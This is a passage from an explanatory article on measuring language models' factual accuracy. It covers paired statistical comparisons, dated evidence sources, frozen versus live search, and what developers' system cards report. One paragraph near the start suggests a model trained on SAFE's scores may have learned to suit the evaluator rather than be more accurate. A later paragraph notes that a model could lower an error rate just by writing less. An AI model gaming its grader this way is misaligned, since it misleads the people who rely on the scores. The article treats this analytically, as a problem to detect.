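This gain differs by 0.45 points from the 3.13-point gain with the December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. That difference, the interaction, is small compared with the uncertainty in the gain itself. FactAlign's lead evidently didn't depend on recent web pages or on the particular sites the search returned.

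FactAlign's training used SAFE's F1@100 to decide which answers to reward, and SAFE also scored the comparison. The model may have learned to write sentences that suit SAFE's extractor or verifier. That would raise its score with either evidence source, so changing the evidence doesn't rule out this explanation. The natural next step would be a paired test of the same released model with a different evaluator, such as VeriScore.

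### What pairing can and can't cancel

Pairing works because some prompts are hard for every model. An obscure person lowers both scores, so the difference between the models varies less from prompt to prompt than the scores themselves. If each model's precision has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across $n$ prompts and the two models' results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

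$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 25 points and 200 prompts, two unrelated sets of prompts ($\rho=0$) would give a 95% margin of 4.9 points. If the models answer the same prompts and their results correlate at 0.8, the margin falls to 2.2 points. Pairing would therefore make a true difference of three points fairly clear, when it would otherwise be hard to distinguish from noise.

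Using one scoring session also removes shifts that affect both models alike, such as an update to the verifier. But it can't remove a shift that affects one model more than the other. Take the earlier equation for a score, $q = f + p(s-f)$, where $p$ is the share of true claims, $s$ the chance of confirming a true claim and $f$ the chance of confirming a false one. If $f$ is the same for models A and B, their scores differ by

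$$q_A - q_B = (p_A-p_B)(\bar{s}-f) + \bar{p}\,(s_A-s_B),$$

where the bars mark averages of the two models. The left-hand term on the right side is the real difference in accuracy, somewhat reduced. The other term comes only from how well the evidence covers each model's claims, and extra prompts don't make it any smaller.

Different training cutoffs can create such a gap. Suppose 80% of each model's claims are true, and an evaluator using a 2023 copy of Wikipedia confirms 90% of true claims about events before the copy was made, no true claims about later events, and 5% of false claims. The older model writes only about the earlier events, while a tenth of the newer model's true claims concern later ones. Then $s$ is 0.90 for the older model and 0.81 for the newer one, so the older model scores 73.0% and the newer one 65.8%, although they are equally accurate. Testing on 10,000 prompts would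 reduce the sampling error but would not remove this difference.

Scoring both models against both the older copy and a 2026 copy would expose this problem. If the 2026 copy confirms 90% of both models' true claims, both score 73%, and the gap of 7.2 points disappears. A large interaction, meaning that the gap between the models changes a lot from one copy to the other, is a reason to distrust the ranking on the older evidence, or at least to repeat the comparison using only claims about events before the older copy's date.

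The effect of obscure claims on scores is harder to detect. If one model writes about early jobs and relatives that neither copy of Wikipedia mentions, it loses points with both copies. The gap between the models can then stay the same (zero interaction) even though the ranking is wrong. Adding a broader source helps more than adding a newer copy. Evaluators can also take an equal number of unsupported claims from each model and have people search for evidence by hand. If they confirm a tenth of one model's claims and a third of the other's, the gap in automatic scores isn't a fair measure of the difference in accuracy.

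Refusals weaken a paired comparison in another way, because the evaluator can compare precision only on prompts that both models answered. Amatya and colleagues dropped ten of 748 prompts for which a FactGRPO response ended before giving an answer, which can't have mattered much. But if a cautious model declined half of the prompts, its refusals would determine which questions counted for both models.

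### Frozen evidence or live search

The strongest argument for a frozen source is that anyone can add a model later and still compute all four scores. A frozen source also makes it easier to detect small changes in a model, which researchers need to do when they compare training methods.

An evidence source frozen at one date can't confirm later events, and developers may start training their models to agree with it. After a few years, a rising score could mean that models have become better at reproducing the old source.

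Live search suits an assistant that answers questions about current events, because the evaluator can find roughly what a careful user would find. But nobody can repeat the test exactly, and this becomes a serious problem over time. An evaluator can recheck last year's answers with today's search, but can't recreate last year's search to check new answers. El Lahib and colleagues found that search engines' date filters let through later information, so the filters don't solve this problem.

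With live search, only three of the four scores are available. In the example, these are the old model's 70 on the old evidence and 74 on current evidence, and the new model's 76 on current evidence. They show that the new model leads by two points on current evidence, but not that it led by only one point on the old evidence, so the interaction remains unknown.

Saving the search results partly solves the problem. The evaluator keeps each query, the pages it returned, the text that the verifier read and the date. Others can then rerun the scoring of those answers, or replace the verifier and see how much the score changes. The saved results are much less useful for a new model, which makes different claims and needs different searches. Even for the same answers, most of the web addresses returned by the searches changed when Rajendhran and colleagues worded the queries differently. Searching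 only the pages saved for older models would disadvantage a new model whenever it mentioned something the older models had left out.

A fixed web collection avoids this if its builders choose the pages by topic rather than by any model's claims. They copy a large number of pages on one date and run their own search engine over the copy, so every model's claims are checked against the same pages. However, the collection can lack relevant pages, as the gaps in the web archive that Pavlíček and colleagues searched show. A larger collection would cover more but cost more to store and search, and copyright may prevent its owners from sharing it.

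A fixed collection is the better choice for research on training methods. Its owners can replace it every year or so if they score several models on both the old and new versions at the changeover. Live search is better for choosing an assistant to use now, as long as all the candidates are scored in the same session.

Either kind of test benefits if the evaluator rescores the same saved answers each time. If their score rises from 70 to 74, something other than the model has changed. Rescoring 500 saved biographies would be a modest expense, about $34 with BAFE or $250 with SAFE at the prices Zhao and colleagues measured.

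### What developers publish

Most readers see factuality scores in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It reports how often the new model's responses contain any error and how often they repeat the flagged one. According to the card, Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings.

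The description of this test omits the evidence source and its date, whether the models could browse, the claim counts and the abstention rates. OpenAI had disclosed more about the GPT-5 generation, for which it published separate charts with browsing on and off.

Claim counts matter here because a single error counts against the whole response. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 9.6% of responses with ten claims contain an error, compared with 33% of responses with 40 claims. A model could improve on this measure just by writing less. For the health tests in the same card, OpenAI publishes length-adjusted scores along with the unadjusted scores and the average number of characters, and it could do the same for hallucinations.

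The choice of conversations may also favour the new model. Suppose two equally accurate models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 100 of these are the same questions. On a test made from the old model's 200 mistakes, the new model has an error rate of 50%, and the old model has one of 100% if it repeats its answers. In practice the bias should be smaller, because an older model may answer correctly on another try and the flagged errors may come from several models. The card doesn't name the earlier models that produced the conversations, so readers can't tell how much this affected GPT-5.6 Sol's result. The measure of repeated errors has the same weakness, since a new model gets a better result if it makes a different mistake.

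OpenAI expects these error rates to be far higher than those in ordinary use. It also says its figures for older models may reflect later versions of those models and differ from the ones it published at launch, so comparing models within the card is safer than comparing them across cards. The same test is the only entry under "Hallucinations" in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The conversations and the grader may have changed across the three documents.

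Anthropic gives a more informative description of Claude Mythos 5.1's results on closed-book questions, which models answer without search. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. If the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, the extra wrong answers slightly outnumber the extra correct ones. Mythos 5.1 would then be the better choice for a user who minds a wrong answer somewhat less than they value a correct one, which readers could not have worked out from an accuracy figure alone.

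Google's researchers published SimpleQA Verified with its questions and answer key. When Google reports a Gemini score on that test, outsiders can check what counted as correct, and other laboratories can run the same questions. They still need to know whether the model could search and how often it declined to answer.

### What to state with a score

Chen and Li recommend saving the answers and evidence from both conditions and publishing all four scores. Amatya and colleagues ask for claim counts, abstention rates, scores that take relevance into account, and code that matches the paper. For factuality scores in general, a usable report needs to state:

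- the version of each model, its reasoning setting, whether it could search and when it wrote the answers
- the version and size of the prompt set, and how the evaluator chose the prompts
- the source and date of the evidence, or the search engine, the date of the search and the number of results that the verifier read
- the extractor and the verifier or judge, with their versions, and the date at which a claim had to be true
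- the average number of claims per answer, how many were supported, contradicted or undecided, and how many prompts each model declined
- the formula, including $K$ if there is one, and the treatment of irrelevant claims, declined prompts and answers without claims
- the difference between the models in a paired comparison, with its uncertainty

For the two models at the start, most of this fits into a short paragraph (the figures are invented, like the scores):

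On 500 biography prompts, the new model had a mean factual precision of 76% and the old model 74%, a paired difference of 2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6). We left out irrelevant claims and any prompt that either model declined. The old model declined 12 prompts and averaged 31 claims per answer, and the new one declined 15 and averaged 29. Neither model could search. The old model answered in January 2025 and the new one in November 2026, and each claim had to be true on the day of the answer. One verifier checked every claim against all of English Wikipedia, copied on 1 November 2026. Against a copy from January 2025, the new model scored 71% and the old one 70%.
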